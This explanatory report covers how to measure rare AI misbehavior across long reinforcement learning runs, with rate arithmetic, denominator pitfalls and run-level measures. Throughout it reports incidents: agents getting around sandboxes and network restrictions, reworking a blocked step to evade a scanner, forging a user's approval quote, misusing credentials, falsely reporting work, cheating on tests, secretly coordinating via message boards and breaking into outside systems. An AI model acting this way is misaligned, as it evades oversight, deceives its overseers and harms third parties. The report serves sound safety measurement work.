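# Measuring rare misbehavior across long reinforcement learning runs

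## How a reinforcement learning run is built, and why rare acts in it matter

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies use it to turn language models, which start out predicting text, into agents that write and run code, search the web and operate software over many steps. This takes a very large number of attempts, and a few of them include unwanted acts, such as deleting a file unrelated to the task or getting around a network restriction. An act that occurs once in a million attempts will almost never appear in a test of a few thousand, but it will probably happen several times over many millions of training attempts.

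### The parts of a run

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains its agents. The paper divides training into three repeating stages. During rollout, the current model works on tasks inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where it can read files and run commands. Software then computes a reward from signals such as exit codes and the share of tests passed. Finally, in the policy update, the algorithm changes the model's weights ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions).

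*Sandman* (2026) describes a bug-fixing setup in which the agent receives a written bug report and a snapshot of the code. The agent runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the training software extracts its changes, applies them to a clean copy of the code in a separate sandbox, and runs the tests there to determine the reward.

A single score says little about which behavior to encourage, so the trainer collects several attempts at the same task and compares them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the arithmetic for one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each attempt *i* in a group gets a reward rᵢ, and its "advantage" is

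Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the successful outputs more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the group.

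*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a small run that trains a model to plan a robot's actions. In each round, the model makes six attempts at each of 64 starting situations, 384 in total, with its weights fixed. The trainer then updates the weights. The team ran nine rounds and reported the model from the end of the sixth, which it chose using a separate set of validation situations. By then the model had made 2,304 attempts. The last three rounds, if they were the same size, added another 1,152 attempts, which could not have influenced the chosen model.

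In this report, an *action* is one thing the model does in its environment, such as a command, a tool call, or a message. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the start of the environment to its end. A *rollout* is one trajectory, or sequence of model outputs and environment responses, sampled from one version of the model. A *run* is one entire training process, from the first rollout to the last update, and a *checkpoint* is a version of the model saved during the run. *Misbehavior* is an act that breaks a stated rule or safety boundary, under a criterion that someone wrote down before counting began.

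### Where rollouts and episodes come apart

Researchers use the word "rollout" loosely. *DeepSeek-R1* says that each "rollout" generates 8,192 outputs, so there the word means a whole batch. If a report used "one incident per thousand rollouts" to mean one per thousand outputs, someone who read "rollout" as a batch would get the rate wrong by a factor of 8,192.

For a question with a written answer, a rollout and an episode are the same thing, but they differ when agents work for hours. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Alibaba in which one attempt can involve hundreds of exchanges with the environment. An agent may hand part of the job to a subagent, which has its own working memory. The software around the agent may also replace a long history with a summary to free up space. Either event splits the record into separate trajectories. If one episode yields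 six trajectories and a subagent misbehaves in one of them, the misbehavior rate is one in one by episode and one in six by trajectory. The trainer in this system also keeps only a limited number of trajectories per episode for the update, so an auditor who reads only the training data could miss the subagent entirely.

Papers also count retries differently. Wang and colleagues treat a task with all its retries as one execution, while *Sandman* uses "attempt" for every start of an agent session, so a session that crashes and restarts counts as two attempts. A long episode may also span more than one version of the model. Huang and colleagues explain that in DeepSeek's system an episode can pause while the weights are updated and then resume, so strictly speaking it contains parts of two rollouts.

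Trainers also discard some attempts. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a run that aimed for 1,024 usable rollouts per update and discarded groups in which every attempt had earned the same reward. Over eleven updates, the system collected 15,323 rollouts against a target of 11,264 usable ones. In *EmbodyAgent* (2026), the trainer rejects failed rollouts whose accumulated text exceeds a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and samples replacements. This saves memory, but it removes long episodes, where misbehavior may be more likely. In a technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a hard task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox around them. The safest denominator for a misbehavior rate is therefore the number of episodes that began, whether or not the algorithm learned from them.

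### Why count during training

Acts during training have effects when they occur, so testing only the finished model is not enough. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model from Alibaba. The company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. It then matched the firewall's timestamps against the training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. In one, the agent had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. No task had called for any of this, and the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs.

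Sandboxes reduce this danger but don't eliminate it. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some sandbox software allows network access by default and that several open-source training packages use no sandbox at all.

Reward can also make a rare act common, since an act that helps to earn a high score becomes more probable at the next update. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that training reinforced attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure, which became more frequent over one run. In the academic experiments of *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training on task reward alone amplified violations that the model already committed and produced new ones. *TAP* (2026) offers one reason. In its tasks, acting without checking first does harm in only about 10% of episodes and saves steps in the rest, so training on the average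 reward favors agents that do not check. But reward does not always make harmful acts more common. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct code, the share of harmful rollouts fell quickly and settled at a low level above zero. The share rose when they added a reward for following instructions, in a test where the instructions themselves called for the harmful act.

Misbehavior in training is also evidence about the model that training produces. The clearest case on record is an incident at OpenAI. In May 2026, during a training run, an agent left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file, and others found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI later found that agents had learned to improvise such channels "in rare cases" in training. In July, agents running a model from that period rebuilt a message board during a cybersecurity evaluation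 and used it to coordinate. They then broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI judges that the earlier reinforcement probably made the idea of a message board more available to the model.

A count of misbehavior in training shows what a model has been capable of doing, but it is still only a rough guide to how often the released version will do it. The model in the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the evaluation ran without the safeguards that surround its products. In a test built afterward, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its production systems could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A released model is also a single checkpoint, and the rate at which an earlier checkpoint misbehaved may not hold for it. Sampling can also differ between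 training and testing. *EmbodyAgent* draws varied outputs in training but always takes the model's most probable next token in testing.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Let *p* be the per-rollout rate, the share of rollouts in which the misbehavior occurs, and *N* the number of rollouts. Assume for now that *p* stays the same throughout and that the rollouts are independent, so that misbehavior in one has no bearing on the next. (Agents that leave one another notes break this assumption.)

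The expected count, the average number of events that the rate implies, is *Np*. The chance that one rollout passes without the event is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is that number multiplied by itself *N* times. Hence

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation works because, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p.

The full distribution of the count *K*, meaning the probability of each possible number of events, is the binomial:

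P(K = k) = C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *N* rollouts contain the event. When *N* is large and *p* small, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answers from a single number, the expected count λ = Np:

P(K = k) ≈ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

For a misbehavior that occurs in one rollout in a million:

| Rollouts (N) | Expected count (Np) | Probability of at least one event |
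|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

People tend to misread the middle row. A one-in-a-million act is far from certain to occur in a million rollouts. The Poisson formula gives a 37% chance of no event, 37% of exactly one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. At a billion rollouts, the act is virtually certain to occur, and the number of occurrences is fairly predictable. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so a mean of 1,000 gives a standard deviation of about 32, and the total would nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100.

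The same formula explains why the percentage of runs with a harmful act is so different from the percentage of rollouts with one. Zhang and colleagues gave a run a score of 1 if any harmful act occurred in it and 0 otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, averaged 74.4% on prompts that supplied only background information, such as an account of office rivalries. That average would be higher if the runs were longer, even if the model behaved no worse in any single rollout. *TAP* shows directly that the chance of at least one harm rises quickly as the same risky request is repeated.

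Inverting the formula gives the number of rollouts needed to find a rare event. Ordinary sampling produces, on average, one hit per 1/p rollouts (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*), so a one-in-a-billion failure takes about a billion rollouts to appear once.

### How many rollouts a real run contains

No laboratory appears to have published the total number of outputs for a current frontier run. The best public count is an old one from *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes training R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with 32 questions per step, 16 outputs per question and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. At a rate of one in a million, a run of that size would produce about five events on average and at least one with a probability of 99.5%. The probability of at least one event in the 2,304 robot-planning episodes would be 0.2%. Developers have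 since spent far more computing power on reinforcement learning, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) already observed, so current runs could produce more than 5.3 million outputs.

Newer figures are daily totals. *Forge*, which describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2.5 model, reports throughput "on the order of millions of samples" a day but does not say that a sample is one rollout. Huang and colleagues report that one unit of DeepSeek's infrastructure serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, including those used for evaluations. If every sandbox held a training rollout, one unit would need eleven months to reach a billion. DeepSeek has several units, so a billion rollouts is physically feasible. Long tasks make that total harder to reach. Wang and colleagues report about 700,000 tokens per rollout for Alibaba's largest model, and a billion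 rollouts of that length would total 700 trillion tokens.

"Billions of rollouts" is therefore an assumption about scale. It is more plausible for short tasks, or for a company's runs added together, than for one run of hours-long episodes. But fewer rollouts do not necessarily mean fewer opportunities to misbehave, because a million episodes with several hundred actions each contain several hundred million actions.

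Public counts of the misbehavior itself are even rarer. OpenAI has studied "millions of model rollouts" in its retrospective reviews and has published curves for a few behaviors in one training run. It has also said, according to CTech, that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment seen in training.

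## Judging one episode and averaging over many rollouts

Two teams can study the same training run and report very different rates of misbehavior without either making a mistake. They may use different rules for deciding whether an episode contains misbehavior, or divide the count by different units.

The rule produces an *episode-level measure*, which is a verdict or severity score for a whole episode. The verdict, Yᵢ, is 1 if misbehavior occurred anywhere in episode *i* and 0 otherwise. A severity score, Sᵢ, grades how bad the misbehavior was.

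### Attempts, successes and severity

A criterion for misbehavior has to specify whether failed attempts count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports figures for both attempted and rewarded cheating. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) An automated classifier searched training episodes for cheating, meaning that the model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. It flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model compared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest share. But on a large family of coding tasks, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes. The model therefore cheated in about a fifth of its episodes if all attempts count, but in about one of every 1,700 if only rewarded cheating counts. The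 two figures may cover somewhat different tasks, but that probably explains little of the gap.

An agent may also start something forbidden and then correct itself. Anthropic's classifier for credential misuse counts such episodes. Another team could reasonably leave them out, or keep Yᵢ = 1 and give them a low severity score.

Severity can refer to what happened or to what could have happened. In one of thousands of trials at an outside testing partner, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the partner's sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model had not hidden its actions, altered anything outside the test or searched for weaknesses. In theory, the same weakness could have let the model run arbitrary code, so a score based on potential harm would have been higher.

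Averaging severity scores can also hide a single severe episode. In Anthropic's automated audit, one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores each session on scales from 1 to 10. If 4,099 sessions score 1 and one scores 10, the mean rises by only 9/4,100, or about 0.002, which nobody would notice. The share of sessions at or above a cutoff is easier to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such a cutoff, which Anthropic used to measure evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model earned a score of 6 or more, meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. Evaluation awareness is not misbehavior, but the same method would work for a severity score, although it would treat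 a 6 and a 10 alike.

### Single actions and whole trajectories

Many safety controls judge actions one at a time, such as by blocking a forbidden command or requiring the user to approve a sensitive one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this failed for an internal model built to work alone for hours or days. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the system that ran the evaluation. After an automated scanner blocked the first attempt, the model reworked it into steps that the scanner would not recognize. OpenAI concluded that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome that nobody would approve.

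In this example, the model wrote openly in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner, so a reviewer who read that one step with the reasoning would probably have caught it. A case from Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1 is a better example. A safety check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model supplied an approving quotation that the user had never written. A reviewer who looked only at the operation and the attached approval would have passed both. The reviewer could find the breach only by comparing the quotation with the earlier conversation.

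To put this formally, let m(aₜ) equal 1 if action *t*, judged alone, breaks a rule. It is tempting to define the episode verdict as the largest of these values:

Yᵢ = max over *t* of m(aₜ).

Reviewing actions one at a time gives the correct misbehavior rate only if every breach shows in a single action and every suspicious action is a breach. The forged approval doesn't show in any single action, so this kind of review can miss it and give a rate that is too low. Deleting a directory can look suspicious even when the user asked for it, and counting it as a breach makes the rate too high.

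Some criteria can't be applied to a single action. For example, one of Anthropic's classifiers looks for episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. The mismatch is misbehavior even if the report reads well and the work broke no rule.

After these failures, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill. The command timed out before it could run, so a severity score based on outcomes would be zero.

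### The effect of length

A longer episode contains more opportunities to misbehave. Suppose each step carries the same small chance *q* of misbehavior and the steps are independent. The chance that an episode of *n* steps contains at least one misbehavior is then

P(Y = 1) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

which is the formula for a run of rollouts applied inside one episode. For a chance of 1 in 100,000 per step:

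| Steps in the episode | Chance of at least one misbehavior |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

An agent that looks extremely safe per step therefore misbehaves in about 1 in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. While *nq* is small, the episode rate is roughly proportional to episode length.

The misbehavior rate can therefore rise even when the model's behavior has not changed. If nine tenths of the episodes in a run last 20 steps and one tenth last 2,000, the same 1 in 100,000 chance per step gives an overall rate of about 0.22%, and the long episodes account for more than nine tenths of it. If the trainer later makes half of the episodes long, the rate rises to 1.0%.

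Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned during training about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. Because episode lengths changed over the run, Anthropic split the episodes at the median length for their type of task. It also separated agentic coding from other work, which made four groups, and pooled the results for each sixth of training. At the start of training, most of the long coding episodes contained such reasoning. The rate then stayed fairly constant within each group.

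The assumption of a constant risk per step is probably too generous to long episodes. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post a result publicly, although its user had told it to post only to an internal channel. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long rollouts. Both effects would make a late step riskier than an early one. The general formula replaces *q* with qₜ, the chance that the first misbehavior comes at step *t* if none has come before:

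P(Y = 1) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Suppose the risk per step is 1 in 100,000 for the first 900 steps and 1 in 10,000 for the last 100. The episode rate is then about 1.9%, and the last 100 steps contribute more than half of it. A test that stopped at step 900 would measure a rate of 0.9%.

Repetition has the opposite effect. An average of one act per 100,000 steps means ten acts per thousand episodes of 1,000 steps. The episode rate is 1% if each act occurs in a different episode. But if misbehaving agents tend to repeat the act ten times in an episode, all ten could fall in one episode, which makes the rate 0.1%. Converting a per-step rate into an episode rate therefore requires knowing how the acts are distributed across episodes.

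Short tests miss some of this risk. Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model as an agent. It later found that the test had not put enough pressure on the model in long-running tasks, partly because very long transcripts are hard for its automated auditor to fake convincingly. The most concerning behavior appeared only afterward, in monitored internal use.

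### The per-rollout rate

When each episode is one rollout, the per-rollout rate *p* is the average of the verdicts:

p = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N.

A training run mixes many kinds of task and many checkpoints, so this single number is itself an average of other rates. Write p(k, c) for the misbehavior rate on task type *k* at checkpoint *c*, and w(k, c) for the share of the run's rollouts that come from that combination. Then

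p = Σ w(k, c) · p(k, c),

where the sum covers every combination of task type and checkpoint. The rate can move because the model changed or because the mixture did.

Laboratories usually estimate *p* from a sample. If every rollout has the same chance of being selected, the estimate is right on average. If reviewers deliberately read a larger share of coding episodes than the run contained, they must weight the results for each type of task by its true share of the run.

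In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported rates from a sample of this kind, with several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Software built on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarized each transcript and rated the summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. An act that the summary left out would probably not have been counted.

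Most notably, the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that offered a shortcut through the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of all training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly one attempt in five. The software also flagged a broader category, in which a blocked model increased its own access to its environment, in about 0.2% of episodes. In a sample of 300,000 transcripts, these rates would mean about 150 episodes with an attempt, 30 with a success and 600 with an increase in access.

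The denominator is every training episode, including those where internet access would have been useless. Anthropic describes the behavior as rare even where it could have worked and helped, but gives no separate rate for those settings. If those settings made up 5% of episodes, the rate of attempts among them would be 1%.

### Episodes, completions and transcripts

Later cards do not repeat these figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a training review of similar size but gives its findings in words. The most notable was illegible reasoning in a few training environments. The September card for Mythos 5.1 returns to rates per training episode, though for different behaviors. All three cards also report on internal use, where the unit is the completion. Figures from the four most recent Mythos models look comparable until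 one reads the last column:

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Attempts to get around network restrictions in training | about 0.05% | Training episodes |
| Mythos Preview | Attempts to get around restrictions in internal use | under 0.01% | Completions |
| Mythos Preview | Clearly dishonest acts in internal use, by earlier versions | under 0.0002% | Completions |
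| Mythos 5 | Attempts to get around restrictions in internal use | under 0.01% | Completions |
| Mythos 5.1 | False reports about its own work in training | 0.18% | Training episodes in shared environments |
| Mythos 5.1 | Credential misuse in training, including attempts | 0.43% | Training episodes, full mix |
| Mythos 5.1 (as Fable 5.1) | Getting around restrictions in internal use | under 0.01% | Completions |
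| Mythos 5.2 | Evaluation awareness that shaped a choice | 43% | Audit transcripts |

A completion is normally one response from the model, and an agent's session contains many of them. If a session has 200 completions and a misbehaving agent breaks the rule in just one, a rate of 0.01% of completions equals about 2% of sessions. Mythos Preview's rate of "under 0.01%" in internal use and its 0.01% rate of successful bypasses in training could therefore differ by a factor of 200 once converted to the same unit. The two figures also cover different tasks and use different definitions of the act.

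Audit transcripts are a third kind of unit. Anthropic writes the audit's scenarios to provoke bad behavior, so a rate per audit transcript depends heavily on which scenarios it chose. Anthropic says the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

### What an average hides

The credential figure shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing credentials on a fixed set of environments that had also been used to train the oldest models in the comparison. Over the full training mix, it flagged 0.43% of episodes, so all of those episodes came from outside the fixed set. If the other environments made up half of the mix, their rate was 0.86%, and if they made up a tenth, it was 4.3%. A laboratory that tracked only its old environments, which is a sensible way to compare models, would have reported no credential misuse.

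The rate can be higher still in a particular situation. Early in the run, Anthropic's staff noticed that a small fraction of computer-use tasks opened with a login screen, gave the model no credentials, and rewarded guessing. The team then built a test with login screens in new environments, and every production Claude model tried to guess or find credentials in every task. In around 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the environment in more serious ways. The classifier flagged only clear-cut misuse, while the test counted any guess, so 0.43% and 100% measure slightly different things. Still, a behavior can be rare on average and nearly certain in a particular situation.

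Tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, show the same problem with small numbers. Anthropic ran 200 attacks in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 attacks per model. Two succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five against Claude Opus 5 (0.18%), so Fable 5.1 looks safer by share of successful attacks. But Opus 5 looks safer by number of scenarios with a successful attack, because its five failures all fell in one scenario and Fable 5.1's two fell in different ones. Anthropic rightly treats the difference in successful attacks as noise, and the difference in scenarios is no firmer evidence. With more data, the two rankings could both be right, because a model can fail less often than another but in more scenarios.

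How the risk is spread across tasks also determines how many tasks show misbehavior when each one is repeated. Two models can each misbehave in 1% of rollouts, one with a 1% chance on every task and the other by always misbehaving on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. After 100 rollouts per task, the first has misbehaved at least once on about 63% of the tasks, and the second on 1%. The second model's problem is much easier to find and fix, provided that the tests include a task that triggers it.

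An average can also obscure when in the run misbehavior occurs. If a model never misbehaves in the first nine tenths of a run and misbehaves in 1% of rollouts in the last tenth, its overall rate is 0.1%, but the final checkpoint, the one people will use, misbehaves ten times as often. To measure rewarded cheating, Anthropic sampled episodes at every training step and found that Mythos 5.1's rates were roughly stable, which is more informative than the average alone.

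A rate also gives every counted episode the same weight. The 0.2% of Mythos Preview episodes with increased access included cases where the model recovered information deliberately hidden from it and cases where it gained control of a command line through an interface meant to prevent this. The rate could stay the same over a run while the second kind became more common and the first less so. Publishing a separate rate for each level of severity would reveal the shift.

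### Rare harm in the average reward

Training algorithms also use averages. Mean reward favors agents that skip a safety check, and *TAP* measures how strongly this affects training with GRPO. A hidden fact makes the obvious action harmful in 10% of episodes on two of the paper's three task sets and in about 12% on the third, SafeTask. Checking almost always prevents the harm.

Before training, three small open models caused harm in 79% to 92% of risky episodes on SafeTask, but harmful episodes carried only 2% to 10% of the weight in the mean-reward objective. On CAPE-Bench, GRPO raised the share of risky episodes in which one of the models, Qwen3-8B, caused harm from 31.2% to 86.3%. Its success rate on safe episodes also rose, from 64.8% to 85.9%, so anyone tracking only task completion would have seen improvement.

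The paper also measures the chance that at least one of 16 runs of the same request causes harm. On CAPE-Bench, this chance was 38.0% for the untrained Qwen model and 73.9% after GRPO. The episode rates imply nearly the same numbers. When 10% of episodes are risky and 31.2% of those cause harm, about 3.1% of all episodes cause harm, and 16 independent runs at that rate have a 40% chance of at least one harm. After training, the rate is 8.6% and the chance is 76%.

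The SafeTask results are easy to misread without checking the denominators. The untrained Qwen model's harm rate was 91.6% for a single run but 81.2% for at least one of 16 runs, which would be impossible if both figures used the same denominator. The first figure covers only risky episodes, while the second appears to let the risky situation arise at its ordinary rate.

Making the penalty for harm larger barely helps because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in a group of 16 causes harm and the other 15 earn equal rewards, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so the harmful attempt has an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by eight, Qwen still caused harm in 94.3% of risky SafeTask episodes, compared with 99.7% with ordinary GRPO.

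Their alternative, tail-aware post-training, gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls. In the same group of 16, the harmful attempt's advantage becomes about −14.9. In a harmless group split evenly between two rewards, the advantages are close to +1 and −1 under either method. One harmful attempt therefore counts about 15 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with about four times under GRPO. On CAPE-Bench, the method reduced Qwen's harm to zero in the held-out test and raised its success on safe episodes to 94.9%. On SafeTask, however, the model still caused harm in 66.5% of risky episodes.

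## Measures for a whole training run

A laboratory that knows its model misbehaves once in a million rollouts still has to work out what that rate means for the run it is about to start. A *run-level measure* describes misbehavior over the whole run, such as the total number of times it occurs. There are several such measures, and which of two runs ranks worse can depend on the measure used.

Suppose two hypothetical runs have 5 million episodes each. In run A, 500 episodes contain a blocked request to a forbidden website, which reviewers rate 1 on a severity scale from 1 to 10. In run B, five episodes contain such a request, and in a sixth, the agent steals a production password, which reviewers rate 10.

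| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | 500 | 6 |
| Probability of at least one event, judging by the count | practically 100% | 99.75% |
| Episodes until the first event | 9,000 | 700,000 |
| Summed severity | 500 | 15 |
| Worst single event | 1 | 10 |

Run A looks worse on every measure except the last, although only run B contains an act that did damage.

### Five measures and where they mislead

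The *total count* is the sum of the episode verdicts, K = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N, and its expected value is Np. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports this count for an early experiment on safety during training. Two of the researchers watched agents learn three Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause an outcome they had declared catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on their decisions took over. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the count was zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which still means 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

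Another agent in the experiment received a penalty for each catastrophe, but after an initial period nobody blocked its actions. Its total number of catastrophes stayed well below that of the agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the games, so the total would have kept growing in a longer experiment. For this reason, a count of catastrophes means little unless it is reported with the length of the run.

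For rare events, the *probability of at least one event* is about 1 − e^(−Np). Zhang and colleagues estimated this quantity when they reported risky behavior in 74.4% of training runs. It is informative when the expected count, Np, is around 1 or lower. In the table, run A had 83 times as many events as run B, but their probabilities differ by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The *number of rollouts until the first event*, T, follows P(T > n) = (1 − p)ⁿ and has a mean of 1/p. A single observation of T is very noisy. At a rate of one in a million, there is a 5% chance that the first event comes within about 51,000 rollouts and a 5% chance that it takes more than 3 million. If a run of N rollouts ends without an event, we know only that T is larger than N.

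The first event may also be the least important. In the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI investigated, the first event was only a note asking for a missing file. Agents gained unauthorized internet access two weeks later, and administrator rights on the shared server a month after that. Staff first noticed some of this activity in late May, so the date of the first event depends on how closely people were monitoring the agents.

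*Summed severity* is S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N, where an episode without misbehavior scores zero. Its expected value is Np times the average severity of an event. How well the sum compares runs depends on the severity scale. In the table, one stolen password counts as much as ten blocked requests because the scale stops at 10. If the reviewers had instead recorded the cost of repair, at $10 for each blocked request and $2 million for the password, run A would total $5,000 and run B $2,000,050, which reverses the ranking.

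The *worst single event* is M = max(S₁, …, S_N). If p(s) is the share of rollouts with an event of severity *s* or higher, then

P(M ≥ s) = 1 − (1 − p(s))^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N·p(s)).

This measure can depend entirely on luck. If the expected number of password thefts is 0.69 per run, half of all runs will contain at least one. Half the time, one of two identical runs would contain a theft and the other would not, so run B may just have been unlucky. The maximum is also the same for one theft as for forty. If a laboratory published the count at each level of severity, readers could work out every measure in the table except the time of the first event.

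### When the rate changes during the run

The formula Np assumes one rate for the whole run, but training changes the model. Divide the run into stages, with Nⱼ rollouts at rate pⱼ in stage *j*. The expected count is then the sum over the stages:

Λ = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃ + …

The expected number of events in a run, Λ, is the sum of the probabilities of an event in each rollout. This holds even if the events influence one another, because expected values always add. If the rollouts are independent, the probability of at least one event is about 1 − e^(−Λ).

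| Stage | Rollouts | Rate | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.4 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 |
| Late | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Whole run | 5,000,000 | about 1 in 440,000 | 11.3 |

In this example, the last 2% of the rollouts produce 88% of the expected events. A team that measured the rate at an early checkpoint and multiplied it by 5 million would have predicted half an event.

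Rates can change this much in practice. In Road Runner, an early version of the classifier kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to earn extra points by waiting in a corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the classifier did not classify the position as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to the rate without oversight. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled training examples and retrained the classifier, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20.

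In Pong, the probability that the agent would choose a catastrophic action swung repeatedly between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game. Saunders and colleagues measured an average of about 10⁻⁵ attempts per frame. An agent would have that average if it spent one frame in 30,000 at 0.3 and the rest at 10⁻⁹, so a typical frame would be almost useless for estimating the total. The researchers suspected that the updates were making the agent forget why the action was bad. When they switched learning off, attempts fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. When they also made the agent always take its most probable action, attempts fell to zero.

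Gradual changes in the harm rate also matter. If the rate in the *TAP* experiments rose steadily from about 3.1% to 8.6% over 10,000 training episodes, nearly 600 of those episodes would be harmful, compared with 310 if the rate had stayed at the untrained model's level.

### Why the tolerable rate falls as runs grow

The argument for judging a run as a whole is that one severe act can do irreversible harm, so a laboratory should aim for none in the entire run. Runs contain a very large number of rollouts, and the chance of at least one severe act grows with that number. The rate per rollout that a laboratory can tolerate must therefore fall as its runs get larger.

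Let α be the highest probability of a severe event that the laboratory will accept for one run. Requiring 1 − e^(−Np) ≤ α gives

p ≤ −ln(1 − α) / N ≈ α / N.

For α = 1%, the limits are:

| Run | Rollouts | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| The robot-planning run of *AgenticRoboRL* | 2,304 | about 1 in 230,000 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 5.3 million | about 1 in 530 million |
| A hypothetical large run | 1 billion | about 1 in 100 billion |

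Showing that a model meets these limits would take an enormous amount of testing, yet even these limits may be too loose. A laboratory that accepts a 1% risk of a severe event per run and completes 20 independent runs a year has an 18% chance of at least one severe event that year.

**Containment.** Sandboxing raises the tolerable rate of severe misbehavior, because most misbehavior in training then happens where it harms nobody. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes sandboxing the safeguard for the research stage. If only one severe act in a thousand gets out of the sandbox, the limit for a billion-rollout run rises from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100 million. But the limit still falls in proportion to the size of the run, so a run a thousand times larger cancels the benefit.

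A laboratory also cannot treat the strength of its containment as a known constant. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached four unnamed services as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that, and then strengthened its defenses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that those upgrades proved insufficient and that the company paused training again in September.

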